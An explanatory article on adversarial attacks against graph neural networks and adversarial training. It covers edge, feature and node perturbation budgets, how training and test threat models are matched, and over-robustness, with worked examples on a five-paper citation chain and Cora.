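# Matching the attacks used to train and to test robust graph neural networks

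## Background: graph neural networks, attacks and adversarial training

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a network of connected items, such as papers that cite one another, accounts linked as friends, or buyers and the cards they pay with. It classifies each item using both its own attributes and those of its neighbours. Neighbours often carry useful information, since a paper and the papers it cites tend to cover the same subject. But relying on neighbours also makes the model vulnerable, because an attacker who can create or remove a connection may change the prediction for an item without changing the item itself. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, give the example of a credit-scoring system in which fraudsters fake connections to high-credit customers.

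Adversarial training is one defence. At each training step, the developer damages the graph anew, as badly as a given rule allows, and trains the model to give the right answers anyway. After training, a robustness test damages a graph and counts how many answers the model still gets right.

### One layer, and one false edge

Two matrices describe a graph of n nodes. The adjacency matrix A is n × n, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row of attributes per node. In node classification, some nodes have known labels and the model predicts the rest. The usual benchmark is Cora, a citation network. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses a version with 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links, 1,433 word features and seven subject classes, and trains on the labels of only 20 papers per class.

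Their model, the graph convolutional network or GCN, is the one that most attacks on graphs take as their first victim. Each layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \tilde A = A + I .$$

The first input H⁽⁰⁾ is X. Adding the identity matrix I links every node to itself, so that its own features count too. The diagonal matrix D̃ holds a number d̃ᵢ for each node i, equal to its number of neighbours plus one, and scales the features of node j so that they reach node i with weight 1/√(d̃ᵢd̃ⱼ). W holds the learned weights, which are the same for all nodes, and σ is a simple non-linear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. Kipf and Welling stack two such layers, turn the final numbers into class probabilities, and adjust the weights to classify the labelled papers as accurately as possible.

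A graph of five papers in a chain, 1–2–3–4–5, illustrates the arithmetic. The first three papers belong to neuroscience and the last two to genetics, and the features are the counts of the words "neuron" and "gene". To keep the sums short, the model has a single layer, no σ and the identity matrix as W, so the averaged word counts serve directly as scores for the two fields. Paper 1 contains each word once, while paper 2 contains "neuron" twice and "gene" not at all. Paper 1 has one neighbour, so d̃ = 2, and paper 2 has two, so d̃ = 3. The neuroscience score of paper 1 is ½ × 1 + (1/√6) × 2 = 1.32, and its genetics score is ½ × 1 = 0.50. The model classifies paper 1 correctly because of its neighbour, since the paper's own words are split evenly between the two fields.

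Adding one false citation between papers 1 and 5 turns the chain into a ring, so every paper has two neighbours and every weight is 1/3. Paper 1 now scores (1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1.00 for neuroscience and (1 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1.33 for genetics, and the prediction flips. The false edge brings in the words of paper 5 and cuts the weight of the original neighbour from 0.41 to 0.33.

| Paper | "neuron", "gene" | True field | Scores on the true graph | Scores with the false edge 1–5 |
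|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | neuroscience | 1.32, 0.50 | 1.00, 1.33 (wrong) |
| 2 | 2, 0 | neuroscience | 1.74, 0.41 | 1.67, 0.33 |
| 3 | 2, 0 | neuroscience | 1.33, 0.67 | 1.33, 0.67 |
| 4 | 0, 2 | genetics | 0.67, 1.89 | 0.67, 1.67 |
| 5 | 0, 3 | genetics | 0.00, 2.32 | 0.33, 2.00 |

Clean accuracy is accuracy on the unaltered graph, which is 100% here. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a stated attack with a stated limit on the changes, and here it is 80%. The five papers form ten pairs, so there are ten possible single changes, each adding or removing one edge. Checking all ten shows that none lowers accuracy below 80%. Adding edge 1–5 causes paper 1 to be misclassified, adding 3–5 causes paper 3 to be misclassified, removing 1–2 leaves paper 1 with a tie, and the other seven changes alter no predictions.

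Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers, so an attacker who may change several pairs at once has far too many combinations to try. An attack algorithm searches only some of them and may miss the most damaging. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats the result of any attack as an upper bound on a model's robustness, which a better attack can only lower. When the search is small enough to try every option, we can measure how far an attack falls short of the worst case. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018), the attacker may delete a single edge within two links of the targeted paper. The GCN classified 81.0% of Cora's test papers correctly before any attack, 78.5% after random deletion, 71.3% after a search guided by the model's gradients, and 70.7% after an exhaustive search.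 Testing with random deletion alone would have considerably overestimated the model's robustness.

### Which attack?

The false citation above was an evasion attack, because the change was made after training and W stayed the same. A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, so the model learns from the altered graph. Jin and colleagues express both as one problem, in which the attacker looks for the altered graph that does the most harm to a model with trained parameters θ*. The attack is evasion if θ* comes from the clean graph and poisoning if it comes from the altered one. Poisoning is harder to compute, since the attacker has to work out how each change will affect training. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, nevertheless considered it more realistic for transductive learning, in which the test nodes are already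 in the training graph, because the developer then trains on whatever graph is available. The form of adversarial training discussed here defends against evasion.

Attacks differ also in how many nodes they aim at. The algorithm of Zügner and colleagues, Nettack, tries to change the prediction for one target node. It may alter that node directly, or it may work only through other nodes that the attacker controls, which they call an influencer attack. Other attacks try to lower accuracy across the whole graph; the survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018) credits the first of these to Zügner and Günnemann. (The literature calls the two kinds targeted and untargeted, but Dai and colleagues call their own attack non-targeted although it takes one node at a time. They mean that any wrong class will do.)

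This difference affects the score because an attacker who targets nodes one by one can use a different altered graph for each, whereas an attacker who targets the whole test set must use a single graph. In the five-paper example, changing one edge per paper causes papers 1 and 3 to be misclassified, each in its own version of the graph, so robust accuracy is 60%. Changing one edge for all five papers together gives a robust accuracy of 80%, even though the model and the number of changes in each altered graph are the same.

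Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. Jin and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who has the model's parameters, the training data and the labels. A grey-box attacker lacks the parameters but can use the training labels to build a substitute model and attack that; a black-box attacker can do little more than submit inputs and observe the outputs. These categories are not quite settled. Dai and colleagues, for example, separate black-box attackers who see the model's confidence from those who see only the predicted class. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) also distinguishes "vanilla" victim models, trained without regard to attacks, from defended ones. Full knowledge of a defended model has to include knowledge of the defence, which Mujkanovic and colleagues give their attackers. A real fraudster will seldom know so much, but if a test withholds this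 knowledge, its result partly reflects the attacker's ignorance rather than the model's robustness.

### Adversarial training, from images to graphs

Adversarial training came from image recognition, where researchers had already been adding attacked images to the training data. These were typically images altered by a single step in the direction that raises the model's loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) generalised this practice using robust optimisation, which goes back to Abraham Wald. They fixed a set S of permitted changes, in their case all those that change no pixel's value by more than a given amount. The aim of training is then to find the parameters for which the loss is lowest under the worst change in S.

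For graphs, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, write the same objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\tilde G \in \mathcal B(G)}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\, y_i\big).$$

Here B(G) is the perturbation set, which contains every altered version of the graph G that the attacker may choose, such as all graphs within a certain number of edge changes of G. The model f with parameters θ predicts a label for node i, yᵢ is the true label, and the loss ℓ is larger for worse predictions. The sum runs over the m labelled nodes. The inner maximization is an attack that finds the graph in B(G) with the highest loss while the model is held fixed. The outer minimization is training, which chooses θ to make this worst-case loss as small as possible.

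No one can solve either part exactly at a realistic size, so in practice developers alternate between the two. At each step, the developer attacks the current model, updates its parameters on the damaged graph, and then discards that graph because the next version of the model will have different weak points.

If the worst loss over the set is small, no change in the set can fool the model on the training data. Mądry and colleagues point out that this is nearly a tautology, but it is useful because the set is specified in advance. The formula gives no guarantee about changes outside the set. Even for changes inside it, the guarantee is only as reliable as the inner attack, which in practice is an approximate search.

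In a modest first attempt on graphs, Dai and colleagues wanted a method that needed little compute, so they dropped edges at random during training and attacked the finished model as before. On Cora, accuracy under the gradient-guided deletion rose from 71.3% to 72.5%, but clean accuracy also rose, from 81.0% to 81.7%, so the accuracy lost to the attack fell only from 9.7 points to 9.2. On Citeseer, another citation network, it fell from 8.6 points to 7.4. They called this adversarial training, but it involves no maximization, because the edges deleted in training were chosen at random rather than as the most harmful ones that the attack could find, as they were in testing.

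In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained the model against edge changes chosen to maximize its loss. An edge is either present or absent, so it can't be adjusted slightly in the direction of greater loss. They therefore let each possible edge change take any value between 0 and 1 during the search, followed the gradient, and then used the final values as probabilities for sampling actual changes. This made the search fast enough to run inside training, with 20 attack steps for every model update and 1,000 updates where ordinary training needed 200. They also doubled the number of hidden units from 16 to 32 because they considered a robust classifier more complicated.

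Their attacker could add or delete edges, up to 5% of the number in Cora. The attack reduced an ordinary GCN's accuracy from 81.8% to 72.0%, and the adversarially trained one's from 81.9% to 78.0%. Adversarial training appeared to improve robustness without reducing clean accuracy. Gosch and colleagues later traced most of the gain to the experiment's transductive setting, so the figures are better evidence that the method can be run on graphs than of how much robustness it adds.

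Other work of the time used the term "adversarial training" for different methods. *Latent Adversarial Training of Graph Convolution Networks* mentions two from 2019, a regularisation scheme based on the graph structure and a way of making the model's output smoother, and contrasts both with attacks that add or delete edges. According to *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), such methods now perturb node features, the model's weights or the graph structure, so two adversarially trained models may have been trained against quite different perturbations.

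### Two sets

If the developer in the five-paper example expects only false citations, the training set B_train contains the true graph and the six graphs with one extra edge. A small adjustment to W, which multiplies every genetics score by 0.72, is enough to classify all five papers correctly on all seven graphs. This raises robust accuracy against one added edge from 80% to 100%.

But if the test also permits deletions, an attacker can remove the link between papers 4 and 5. Without its genetics neighbour, paper 4 scores 0.82 for neuroscience and 1.00 for genetics under the original weights, which still classify it correctly. The adjusted weights lower the genetics score to 0.72, so the model misclassifies the paper as neuroscience. The trained model therefore has a robust accuracy of 100% when the test excludes deletions and 80% when it permits them, and it fails on a deletion that the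 untrained model withstands.

The developer picks B_train, the set in the min-max formula. The tester picks B_eval, the set used in the test, and often searches it with a different algorithm. The two sets need not be the same, and a table that reports robust accuracy may not make clear whether they were. A difference between them need not do harm. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes detectors of malicious network traffic that were trained on light changes to the traffic graph and still did better than detectors without such training when tested on heavier changes.

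## What an attacker may change in a graph

An attacker can alter a graph's edges or node attributes, or add new nodes. Defining a perturbation set means choosing which of these changes to allow and how much of each. The set always includes the unaltered graph, since an attacker may choose to change nothing.

### Edges

An attacker changes edges by flipping pairs of nodes. A flip adds the edge if it is absent and removes it if it is present. Let P be a matrix with a 1 for each pair that the attacker flips and a 0 elsewhere. The altered adjacency matrix is then

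$$\tilde A = A + (J - 2A)\odot P ,$$

where every entry of J is 1 and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The graphs here are undirected, so P is symmetric. With a global budget of Δ flips, the perturbation set is

$$\mathcal B_{\Delta}(G)=\Big\{(\tilde A, X)\;:\;\sum_{i<j}P_{ij}\le \Delta\Big\}.$$

The sum runs over i < j so that each pair counts once. The chain of five papers has ten pairs, so a budget of one flip allows 11 graphs and a budget of two allows 56. On Cora, a budget of two flips allows about 6.7 trillion graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues place no other limit on their attackers.

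Under a global budget alone, the attacker may spend every flip on the same node. Local budgets rule this out by giving each node i its own limit:

$$\mathcal B_{\Delta,\Delta^{(l)}}(G)=\Big\{(\tilde A, X)\;:\;\sum_{i<j}P_{ij}\le \Delta,\quad \sum_{j}P_{ij}\le \Delta^{(l)}_i\ \text{ for every node } i\Big\}.$$

(The corresponding definition in the adversarial training paper by Gosch and colleagues contains a slip. It takes the ℓ₀ norm of a node's summed changes, which can only be 0 or 1, and in that sum an addition cancels a deletion. The limit above is the one that their attack enforces.)

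Gosch and colleagues set the local budget of a node with d neighbours at ⌊d/2⌋, except on arXiv, a citation graph of about 170,000 papers, where they use ⌊d/4⌋.

| Neighbours | Flips allowed, ⌊d/2⌋ | Most that the attacker can do to the node's edges | Flips allowed, ⌊d/4⌋ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | nothing | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | remove one of three, or add one false neighbour to three true ones | 0 |
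| 10 | 5 | remove five of ten, or add five false neighbours to ten true ones | 2 |

A flip uses up budget at both ends of the edge. A node of degree 1 has a local budget of 0, so the attacker can't remove its only edge or connect it to another node, however large the other node's budget. This matters a good deal on Cora-ML, another citation network, where according to Gosch and colleagues most nodes have fewer than three neighbours, and so a local budget of 0 or 1.

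The half-degree rule also ensures that a node's true neighbours outnumber its false ones by at least half its original degree d. If a is the number of false edges added to the node and r is the number of true edges removed, then a + r ≤ d/2. The node keeps d − r true neighbours, which is at least d/2 + a. Even if the attacker uses up every node's local budget, it flips at most half as many node pairs as the graph has edges, so a global budget above 50% of the edges has no effect once the local budgets are in place.

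On the five-paper chain, papers 1 and 5 have one neighbour each and a local budget of 0, while papers 2, 3 and 4 have a budget of 1. The attacker can therefore flip only the pairs 2–3, 3–4 and 2–4, and only one of them, because any two share a paper. None of these flips changes a prediction, and robust accuracy is 100%, compared with 80% for the same model under a global budget of one flip.

Even if a local budget stops an attacker from changing any of a node's edges, the attacker may still change the prediction for that node by changing a neighbour's other edges, because a two-layer GCN also uses information from the neighbours of neighbours.

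### Features and new nodes

If the features are binary, as in Cora, where each records whether a word occurs in a paper, the natural unit of change is one bit. With F features per node, the set is

$$\mathcal B_{\Delta_X}(G)=\Big\{(A,\tilde X)\;:\;\tilde X\in\{0,1\}^{n\times F},\ \sum_{i,k}\big|\tilde X_{ik}-X_{ik}\big|\le\Delta_X\Big\}.$$

Summing over k alone gives a limit for each node, as with edges. Cora has about 3.9 million feature bits, slightly more than its number of pairs of papers.

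For continuous features, counting changes makes less sense, because the attacker could change one number enormously. The usual limit is a ball around each node's original features xᵢ:

$$\mathcal B_{\delta,p}(G)=\Big\{(A,\tilde X)\;:\;\|\tilde x_i-x_i\|_p\le\delta\ \text{ for every node } i\Big\}.$$

With p = ∞, no single feature may change by more than δ, as in the attacks Mądry and colleagues used on pixels. With p = 2, δ limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered features. The same δ allows much larger changes under p = ∞. With 100 features, for example, the attacker can move each one by δ, which adds up to a straight-line distance of 10δ. Suppose that word counts are continuous, that δ = 1, and that the attacker may alter only paper 1 of the chain, which contains "neuron" once and "gene" once. Under p = ∞, the attacker can delete "neuron" and add a second "gene".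 Paper 1 then scores 0.82 for neuroscience and 1.00 for genetics, so the prediction flips. Under p = 2, the most damaging change leaves the scores at 0.96 for neuroscience and 0.85 for genetics, so the prediction stays the same.

Both formulas leave A unchanged, but a developer can combine a feature budget with an edge budget. Few have tested defences with both budgets. Mujkanovic and colleagues examined seven defences, only one of which came with any discussion of altered features.

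Adding nodes enlarges both matrices. If E records the edges between old and new nodes and C the edges among the new ones, the attacker builds

$$\tilde A=\begin{pmatrix}A & E\\ E^{\top} & C\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tilde X=\begin{pmatrix}X\\ X_{\text{new}}\end{pmatrix},$$

and the set needs three limits:

$$\mathcal B_{k,b,\mathcal R}(G)=\big\{(\tilde A,\tilde X)\;:\;\text{at most } k \text{ new nodes, each with at most } b \text{ edges and features in } \mathcal R\big\}.$$

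The other two limits barely restrict the attacker without the range R, because the attacker chooses all the features of a new node. If a sixth paper cites paper 1 and contains "gene" once, paper 1 scores 1.00 for neuroscience and 0.74 for genetics. If the sixth paper contains "gene" twice, the genetics score rises to 1.15 and the model misclassifies paper 1.

The limit b applies to the new nodes but not to the old nodes they attach to. Ten new nodes with one edge each can all attach to the same old node, so a paper with a single true neighbour may end up with ten false ones. Preventing this requires a local budget for the old nodes.

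### What a percentage refers to

Papers usually state an edge budget as a percentage ε, which is informative only if the reader knows what it is a percentage of. Gosch and colleagues write that 5% on Cora-ML is 798 changes and that the average degree is 5.68. Readers can work out from these two figures how they counted.

If 798 is 5%, the full count is 15,960. Each edge adds one to the degree of two nodes, so the average degree, 5.68, is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes. The graph would have about 5,620 nodes (2 × 15,960 / 5.68) if 15,960 counted every edge once, and about 2,810 (15,960 / 5.68) if it counted every edge twice. Descriptions of Cora-ML usually give 2,810 nodes for its largest connected part, which the experiments use. So 798 almost certainly counts each edge twice, once in each direction, and 5% of the edges is 399.

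Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) count each edge once and arrive at 263 changes for Cora in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, a separate paper with the same first author.

| Graph | How edges count | Edge count | 5% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | once | 7,980 | 399 |
| Cora-ML | twice | 15,960 | 798 |
| Cora | once | 5,278 | 263 |
| Cora | twice | 10,556 | 527 |

(Even the single count depends on the version of the dataset. The 5,429 links in Kipf and Welling's description of Cora would give 271.)

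Counting each edge twice is harmless if the tester also counts each flip twice. A flip alters two entries of the adjacency matrix, one for each direction, so Mujkanovic and colleagues write the global budget as ‖Ã − A‖₀ ≤ 2Δ, where the ℓ₀ norm counts the entries that differ. If the tester lets the attacker alter 5% of the 15,960 entries, or 798, the attacker can make 399 flips, which is 5% of the edges. But if the tester treats 798 as the number of flips, the attacker can change 10% of the edges. If the tester instead counts edges once, obtains 399, and applies it as a limit on matrix entries, the attacker can make only 199 flips, or 2.5%. A reader who sees "5%" in all three cases cannot tell that one attacker had four times the budget of another.

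Gosch and colleagues use the 798 figure to argue that global budgets are too generous. They put the usual budget at 100 times the average degree or more, but on the corrected count it is 70 times. This hardly weakens their argument, since 399 flips could still give any ordinary node far more false edges than real ones.

Their own experiments measure ε against the nodes under attack and not the whole graph. For a set T of targeted nodes with degrees d_u, the global budget is

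$$\Delta=\Big\lfloor \varepsilon\sum_{u\in T}\frac{d_u}{2}\Big\rfloor .$$

The same ε then gives different numbers of flips in training and testing. Their test set holds 10% of the nodes, which is 281 on Cora-ML. If these have the average degree of 5.68, a budget of 20% allows 159 flips, or about 2% of all the edges in the graph. If the attacker targets 2,000 nodes with an average degree of 5 in training, the same 20% allows 1,000 flips, more than six times as many. Degrees tend to be lower in their training graph because it lacks the validation and test nodes and their edges. The budget per targeted node is similar, at 0.50 flips in training and 0.57 in testing, which is presumably the reason for the formula.

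The same percentage can allow many more flips per target when the budget is relative to the whole graph. If the attacker may flip 5% of all edges in Cora-ML and aims only at the 281 test nodes, the 399 flips come to 1.4 per target, which would be a budget of 50% under the formula above. A 5% budget in one paper can therefore be twice as large as a 25% budget in another.

Local budgets also differ between the two graphs. A node with one neighbour in the training graph may gain a second when the test nodes are added, which raises its budget under the half-degree rule from 0 to 1.

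### Changes that nobody would notice

In image recognition, the argument for small budgets is that people can see whether the right label has changed. If an altered picture of a cat still looks like a cat, a classifier that labels it anything else is wrong. But nobody can check a large graph by looking at it. Most nodes also have so few edges that a handful of edge flips may replace a node's whole neighbourhood, and then it is no longer clear that the old label is right.

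Attackers do use this freedom. Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with PR-BCD, a gradient-based attack that has only a global budget, at 10% and 25%. They report that the number of false edges exceeded the degree of most successfully attacked nodes, though in the figure's caption they claim this only for a notable number. This was part of their reason for developing LR-BCD, which also respects local budgets.

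One response is to allow only changes that preserve some overall property of the graph. Nettack, the attack on single nodes by Zügner and colleagues, makes only edge flips that keep the degree distribution close to the original. The idea is that a defender who monitors the graph would notice a sudden change in the distribution. Zügner and colleagues assume that degrees follow a power law, which is not true of every real network.

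An attacker can rewire much of a graph without changing any node's degree. In *Revisiting Robustness*, Gosch and colleagues replace two edges, i–j and u–v, with i–v and u–j, so every node keeps the same number of neighbours. If the first edge joined two nodes of one class and the second joined two nodes of another, both new edges run between classes. Repeating this exchange turns a graph whose edges mostly join nodes of the same class into one whose edges mostly join nodes of different classes.

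The five-paper chain is long enough to try this swap. Exchanging the endpoints of 1–2 and 5–4 removes both edges and adds 1–4 and 5–2. The result is again a chain, 1–4–3–2–5, so every statistic of the bare structure is unchanged. But only one of the four citations now joins papers in the same field, down from three. The model misclassifies paper 1 as genetics, and its prediction for paper 4 is a tie.

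The exchange above also preserves degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree, because it pairs endpoints of equal degree. In 2021, Li and colleagues proposed using this property to measure how noticeable an attack is. The attacks they studied did considerable damage but changed assortativity by a few percentage points at most.

Chen and colleagues proposed a more local check in 2022, which compares each node's features with a weighted sum of its neighbours' features. Attacks that add nodes produce some nodes that look unlike their neighbours, and a similarity threshold can exclude these. Flipping edges barely changes this similarity, so the check is more useful against added nodes than against changed edges. An attacker can still pass the check by linking a node to members of another class that have similar features.

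### Graphs whose best classifier can be worked out

Measuring how often a budget includes changes that alter the right answer requires an independent way to determine that answer. Gosch and colleagues obtained one by generating the graphs themselves with contextual stochastic block models, which produce a graph from a few explicit probabilities. Each node is assigned one of two classes with equal probability. Its 21 features are drawn from a normal distribution around the mean of its class, and the distance between the two means is K times the standard deviation σ. Two nodes of the same class share an edge with probability p = 0.63%, and two nodes of different classes with probability q = 0.15%. Gosch and colleagues chose these values to imitate Cora. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, a node has on average about three neighbours of its own class and fewer than one of the other.

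Since the probabilities are known, Bayes' rule gives the most likely class for any node, and no classifier can do better on average. Write x for the node's features, μ and −μ for the two class means, and n₁ and n₀ for its number of neighbours in each class. Leaving out a very small contribution from the edges that are absent, the rule comes to

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{class }1)}{P(\text{class }0)}\;\approx\;\frac{2\,\mu^{\top}x}{\sigma^2}+(n_1-n_0)\,\ln\frac{p}{q}.$$

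A positive total means class 1. With these values ln(p/q) is 1.44, so each neighbour multiplies the odds by 4.2. The features are weaker evidence when K is small, contributing K²/2 on average, or 0.5 at K = 1. An attacker who wants to change the right answer can add an edge to a node in the other class or remove an edge to a node in the same class. Either change lowers the total by 1.44. This agrees with the paper's theorem that, on such graphs, an attack using only these two moves can succeed with the fewest possible flips.

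If a node has three neighbours of its own class and one of the other, the half-degree rule allows at most two flips. Two are enough to cancel the evidence from its edges, leaving only the features. At K = 1 the features alone identify the right class 68.4% of the time, so two flips change the right answer for roughly a third of such nodes, even though the rule keeps true neighbours in the majority.

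For the full experiment, Gosch and colleagues generated ten training graphs at each value of K and added 1,000 new nodes to each graph, one at a time. The attacker could flip only edges of the new node v, which gives a smaller set than those above:

$$\mathcal B^{(v)}_{\Delta}(G)=\Big\{(\tilde A,X)\;:\;\sum_j P_{vj}\le\Delta,\ \text{ and } P_{ij}=0 \text{ unless } i=v \text{ or } j=v\Big\}.$$

Each new node was connected to Δ nodes of the other class to check whether Bayes' rule would then classify it differently. All figures are percentages.

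| | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy from features alone | 59.0 | 68.4 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
| Best possible accuracy from features and edges | 90.3 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 97.4 | 99.8 |
| Nodes whose right answer changes, Δ = 1 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Δ = 2 | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Δ = 3 | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
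| Δ = 4 | 73.0 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| Δ = the node's degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Δ = the node's degree plus two | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

The problem is serious where the edges matter and nearly disappears where the features are enough on their own. The results also qualify a claim in the adversarial training paper, which cites this work for the view that making more edge changes than a node's degree usually alters the right answer. Two flips beyond the degree alter it for most nodes at every K up to 3. When the number of flips equals the degree, the right answer changes for slightly more than half the nodes at K = 1 and for well under half at K = 2.

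### Over-robustness

These results call for a narrower definition of an adversarial example. Let f be the model and g the best possible classifier, and let both be right about a node in the clean graph G, so that f(G) = g(G). In the terms of Gosch and colleagues, an altered graph G̃ is

- adversarial if g(G̃) = g(G) but f(G̃) ≠ g(G): the right answer is the same and the model has abandoned it;
- over-robust if g(G̃) ≠ g(G) but f(G̃) = g(G): the right answer has changed and the model has stuck to the old one.

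A model that assigns every node to class 1 has no adversarial examples, so it is perfectly robust by the ordinary measure. Its flaw shows up only under the second definition.

To measure over-robustness, they count how many flips a prediction withstands, divide by the node's degree, and average over the test nodes. This gives the ordinary robustness R(f). They then repeat the count but stop at the point where the right answer changes, which gives R(f, g). The over-robust share is

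$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

A model's prediction for a node of degree 4 might withstand four flips even though the third flip changes the correct answer. Only the first two flips then count as genuine robustness, so the node's over-robust share is 50%.

The experiments covered six graph neural networks, with an attack budget equal to each node's degree. One attack connected the node to the members of the other class with the most similar features. This attack is deliberately weak because it changes the right answer as fast as any other attack but does little to change the model's prediction. Under it, 30.3% of the GCN's measured robustness at K = 0.5 was over-robustness, and all six networks had a substantial share wherever the edges mattered. A model that ignores edges has the highest possible share, since no edge change can affect its prediction. That maximum was 43% at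 K = 0.1, and the graph networks came close to it.

Under Nettack, the share of the GCN's measured robustness that was over-robustness fell from 30.3% to 11.4% at K = 0.5. The model was the same, so much of the larger figure was due to the weakness of the attack that produced it. The remaining 11.4% is still undesirable, and requiring Nettack's attacks to preserve the degree distribution would not reduce it, since preserving it had no effect on over-robustness in the experiments.

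The over-robust share also fell when the model used known labels at test time. Label propagation passes known labels along the edges to neighbouring nodes. Combining it with the GCN reduced the share under the weak attack from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy.

The min-max objective used in adversarial training keeps the original label yᵢ for every graph in B(G), so when a change to the graph alters the correct label, the objective penalises a model for predicting the new one. At K = 1 and Δ = 3, a model that met this objective perfectly would be wrong on 47% of the altered graphs in the experiment. This conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the choice of set. Gosch and colleagues prove that there is no conflict for a newly added node if robustness means agreeing with the best classifier even when its answer changes, because the best classifier has neither adversarial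 nor over-robust examples.

### Real graphs, and the case for a plain budget

The over-robust share can't be computed on real graphs, because nobody has the best classifier for them, so the evidence is indirect. Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with a version of their weak attack in which all the false edges led to nodes of the same wrong class. Most predictions withstood several times as many flips as the node had neighbours. For nodes with a single neighbour, the median was more than ten flips. It is hard to believe that a paper with one true citation and ten false ones, all to the same other subject, still gives the model good grounds for the original label. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that this is a conjecture, and it concerns roughly the most robust quarter of the predictions. The least robust quarter probably includes ordinary adversarial examples.

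A tester may reasonably argue that a plain budget is still a usable worst case, because it allows all the harmless-looking changes along with the doubtful ones. A model that keeps the correct label on every allowed graph also keeps it on those where the label is beyond dispute, whatever the best classifier would predict for the rest. The experiments give this argument some support. Ranking models by ordinary robustness gave results consistent with the stricter measure when the attack was strong, but the two rankings could differ significantly when it was weak. A plain budget can therefore be used to compare models if the attack is strong, though a model may still get a higher absolute score by ignoring the graph's edges.

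The correct label for a node after an attack also depends on the application. The synthetic experiments apply Bayes' rule as if every edge were genuine evidence of a node's class. A fraudster who buys ten connections to respectable customers has changed that evidence but is still a fraudster, so a model should keep the old label however many false edges are added. Gosch and colleagues have a different case in mind when they recommend label propagation. In their case, an attacker takes over a genuine social media account and behaves maliciously while trying to stay undetected. The correct label has then changed, and a model that keeps the old one will miss the attack. The same edge flips might therefore belong in the perturbation set for fraud detection but not in the one for account takeovers.

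So the choice requires knowledge of the application that the graph alone doesn't provide. In their adversarial training paper, Gosch and colleagues say there is no clear way to find the best local budget and leave it to experts in each field. They call ⌊d/2⌋ reasonable for most of their datasets, and they also relied on judgment to set the smaller budget for arXiv.

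## What it means for training and testing to share a threat model

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge, the permitted changes and the method of search. Gosch and colleagues take this division from a 2018 review by Biggio and Roli and use it to describe LR-BCD. In LR-BCD, the attacker tries to get as many target nodes as possible misclassified, knows the model and the data completely, flips edges within a global and a local budget, and uses the gradient to search for which edges to flip. Training and testing are consistent if they have the same goal, knowledge and rule for permitted changes, and the search in testing is at least as strong as the one in training.

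In adversarial training, the attacker alters one graph to raise the total loss over all its labelled nodes. A consistent test therefore also alters one graph to attack all the test nodes together. Attacking each node separately gives the attacker a new budget for every node, which lowered robust accuracy from 80% to 60% in the five-paper example.

The inner attack has full access to the current model because the model's developer runs it. A test attacker who knows less about the model searches the same set less effectively. Mujkanovic and colleagues write that such attacks probe only a "narrow subset" of perturbations.

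The permitted changes have to follow the same rule in training and testing, but they needn't produce the same graphs. If the test nodes join the graph after training, B_train contains altered versions of the training graph and B_eval contains altered versions of a larger one. The rule includes the size of the budget, so that has to match too. Gosch and colleagues report one table of results with matching attack types in training and testing, but they trained the models at ε = 20% and tested them at 10% and 25%, so none of the robust accuracies in the table comes from an exact match.

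### Sharing a set and sharing an attack

The search is the one part that should usually differ between training and testing. Suppose a set contains 100 altered graphs, and the inner attack used in training, which has to be fast, only ever finds 30 of them. Training then protects the model against those 30. If the tester runs the same attack, it checks only those 30 graphs, and the model appears robust to all 100. A sound test uses the same set but searches it more thoroughly. Gosch and colleagues run 20 attack steps at each training step and 400 or more in the test.

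Experiments on images show why sharing an attack algorithm should be distinguished from sharing a set of allowed perturbations. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) compares adversarial training with purification, which tries to remove a perturbation before classifying the image. When the attack algorithm changed but the set stayed the same, adversarially trained models generalised better than purification methods. When the set changed, for example from a limit on each pixel to a limit on the overall distance, adversarial training gave little protection and purification did better.

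### Four relations

B_eval may be the same as B_train, narrower, wider or different in kind. The five-paper chain has an example of each. In that chain, the developer trained on the true graph and the six graphs with one false citation, and multiplied every genetics score by 0.72.

| B_eval compared with B_train | Graphs in B_eval | Robust accuracy of the adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | the true graph and all six with one added edge | 100% |
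| Narrower | the true graph and the three with an added edge at paper 1 | 100% |
| Wider | the true graph and all ten with one edge added or removed | 80% |
| Different in kind | the true graph and the four with one edge removed | 80% |

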